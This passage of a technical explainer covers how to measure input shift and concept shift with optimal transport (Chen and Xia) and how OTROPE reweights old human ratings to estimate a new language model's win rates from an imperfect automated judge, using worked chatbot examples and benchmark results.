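Suppose the chatbot's refund deadline changes in the same month that refunds grow from 10% to 50% of its questions. Its error rate rises from 4.8% to 33.5%. On the shared distribution, which is 79% bills and 21% refunds, the error rate is 7.8% with the old answers and 15.0% with the new ones. The method therefore attributes 7.2 points of the 28.7-point rise to concept shift and the rest to the change of topics. If the topics had not changed, the new deadline would have added only 3.5 points. The share attributed to each cause thus depends on the mix of topics used to compare the old and new answers.

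Liu and colleagues think concept shift is common in tables because important variables are missing, such as local economic conditions that affect a person's income. They expect strong concept shift to be less likely in language, where the text usually contains most of what is needed to answer. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) also describes input shift as dominant in language.

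This is plausible for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive, but less convincing for a chatbot. The question "How long do I have to return this?" contains neither the date nor the shop's current policy, so the right answer depends on variables missing from the input, as it does in tabular data.

### Measuring both shifts with transport

A shared distribution requires inputs that occur in both data sets, and exact prompts seldom appear in both. Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that without overlap, the usual definition of concept shift has no fixed value, because it compares the old and new answers to the same input and some inputs have only one of the two.

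Their solution is to compare answers to *similar* inputs. They first find the coupling $\gamma^*$ that turns the old inputs into the new ones at the lowest cost under entropic optimal transport. The minimum, $S_{\mathrm{input}}$, measures input shift. Concept shift is the average distance between the answers to the paired inputs:

$$S_{\mathrm{concept}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma^*}\big[W_1(P_{Y|x},\,Q_{Y|x'})\big].$$

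The entropy term makes the coupling unique, so the definition gives a single value even if no input recurs. The two measures then limit the risk on the new data:

$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+L_fL'\,S_{\mathrm{input}}+L\,S_{\mathrm{concept}}.$$

Here $L_f$ limits how fast the model's output changes with its input, $L'$ limits how fast the loss changes with the output, and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the right answer. This bound extends the transport bound for a fixed model with a Lipschitz loss by adding a term for changes in the right answers.

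Chen and Xia also correct the input distance for sampling error. They split each sample into halves, written $P',P''$ and $Q',Q''$, and compute

$$\Big|\tfrac12W(P',Q')^2+\tfrac12W(P'',Q'')^2-\tfrac12W(P',P'')^2-\tfrac12W(Q',Q'')^2\Big|^{1/2}.$$

Suppose the old and new halves are 0.52 apart, but two halves of the same sample are 0.50 apart. The corrected distance is $\sqrt{0.52^2-0.50^2}\approx0.14$, so most of the raw distance came from sampling.

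The researchers tested the method on enzymes and images. They trained a model on 60 enzyme families and used it to predict a stability temperature for 120 others. The estimated bound was generally just above the actual error, and concept shift between families was large. The bound also followed the error on two image tasks, though it was much looser for the more complex task.

Chen and Xia report no tests on text, where the method would face several obstacles. It needs correct answers for samples of both old and new data, so an operator who has only prompts can't use it. Similar questions can also have very different answers. If an old question is about the capital of Austria and a new one is about the capital of Australia, the coupling may pair them and count the difference between Vienna and Canberra as concept shift, although no fact has changed. Chen and Xia also acknowledge that $L_f$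 is hard to analyse for large networks, and in their image tests they avoid this by applying the bound only to a model's last layer.

### Estimating performance from old labels

Transport methods can also estimate a model's performance after a shift without using the distance as a predictor. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) considers a developer who has human ratings of an old model's answers and wants to know how people would rate a new model. The developer also has unrated answers from the new model and an automated judge that can score any answer, but not very reliably.

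The average of the judge's scores for the new model includes the judge's errors. Subtracting the judge's average error on the old answers may not correct this, because its average error on the new answers may be different. Suppose the judge overrates long answers by 0.2 and scores short ones correctly. If 20% of the old answers are long, its average error on them is 0.04. If 80% of the new model's answers are long, its average error on those is 0.16. An average score of 0.75 for the new model should then be corrected to 0.59, but subtracting the old average error gives 0.71.

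The old answers therefore need new weights, so that long ones count for 80% of the correction. In principle, the right weight for an old answer is the probability that the new model would give it, divided by the probability that the old model would. This likelihood ratio fails for long answers because it is a product over all their tokens. Suppose each token multiplies the ratio by either 1.2 or 0.8, with equal chance. The average ratio is 1 at any length, but a typical ratio is about 0.017 after 200 tokens and 0.00004 after 500. In most samples, nearly all the weights are close to zero, and so is the correction, but occasionally one enormous weight determines the estimate. Companies also often don't reveal the probabilities needed to compute the ratio.

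OTROPE chooses the weights by transport between embeddings. Let $z_i$ be the $n$ rated old prompt–answer pairs and $\tilde z_j$ the $N$ unrated new ones, and let $e$ be the embedding. The weights solve

$$\min_{w}\ W\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\delta_{e(z_i)},\ \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\delta_{e(\tilde z_j)}\Big),\qquad w_i\ge0,\quad \sum_iw_i=1,$$

where $\delta$ marks a single point in the embedding space. With $g$ for the human rating and $\hat g$ for the judge's, the estimate is

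$$\frac1N\sum_j\hat g(\tilde z_j)+\sum_iw_i\big(g(z_i)-\hat g(z_i)\big).$$

Because the weights in this problem are free to vary, the optimal plan sends each new answer to its nearest old one, and $w_i$ is the share of new answers whose nearest old answer is $z_i$. The version in the experiments adds an entropy term, which spreads each new answer's weight over several old ones.

Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the samples grow if the judge's error changes smoothly across the embedding space and the old answers cover every region the new ones occupy. The estimate's error shrinks slowly in high dimensions, so they first reduce the number of dimensions. Even with badly chosen weights, the estimate approaches the true value if the judge becomes accurate enough, because little error is left to correct.

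#### Results on human preferences

The researchers tested OTROPE on two collections of human preferences, RewardBench 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Chatbot Arena for the two GPT models. They estimated how often people would prefer each model's answers to its opponents' answers. The judge was a weighted panel of small models with fewer than 15 billion parameters each. The table shows the average error of the estimated win rate in percentage points.

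| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, corrected with equal weights | 13.9 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Panel, corrected with estimated likelihood ratios | 12.5 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Panel, corrected with OTROPE | 10.3 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge | 15.9 | 15.3 | 22.8 |

OTROPE had the lowest error in every column. The improvement is clear for the two GPT models. For Claude, the error had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across the ten runs, so OTROPE's advantage of about 2 points over likelihood ratios could easily be chance. Token probabilities were unavailable, so the second row uses a classifier to approximate the ratios and doesn't show how exact ratios would perform.

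The choice of embedding can matter too. When Xiang and colleagues replaced their embedding model with counts of words and word pairs, the error for GPT-4 rose from 2.9 to 11.4 points when the panel decided by majority vote, though they describe the results as generally comparable. All the target models are much older than current frontier models.

In these tests the model changes, but the questions come from the same distribution. The weights apply to pairs of prompts and answers, so the method could in principle also handle a change in users' prompts. It can't handle concept shift, because it assumes people would still rate the old answers the same way. After the refund deadline changes, the nearest old answer to "You have 30 days" is another "You have 30 days" that a person marked correct before the change. The chatbot's estimated error rate would therefore stay near 4.8%, although the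 true rate is 8.3%.

The operator can detect the difference by checking new answers by hand. A random sample of 400 gives an estimated error rate with a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is usually small enough to notice a rise of 3.5 points. Liu and colleagues came to a similar conclusion for tabular data, where a small amount of labelled data from the new distribution "goes a long way".
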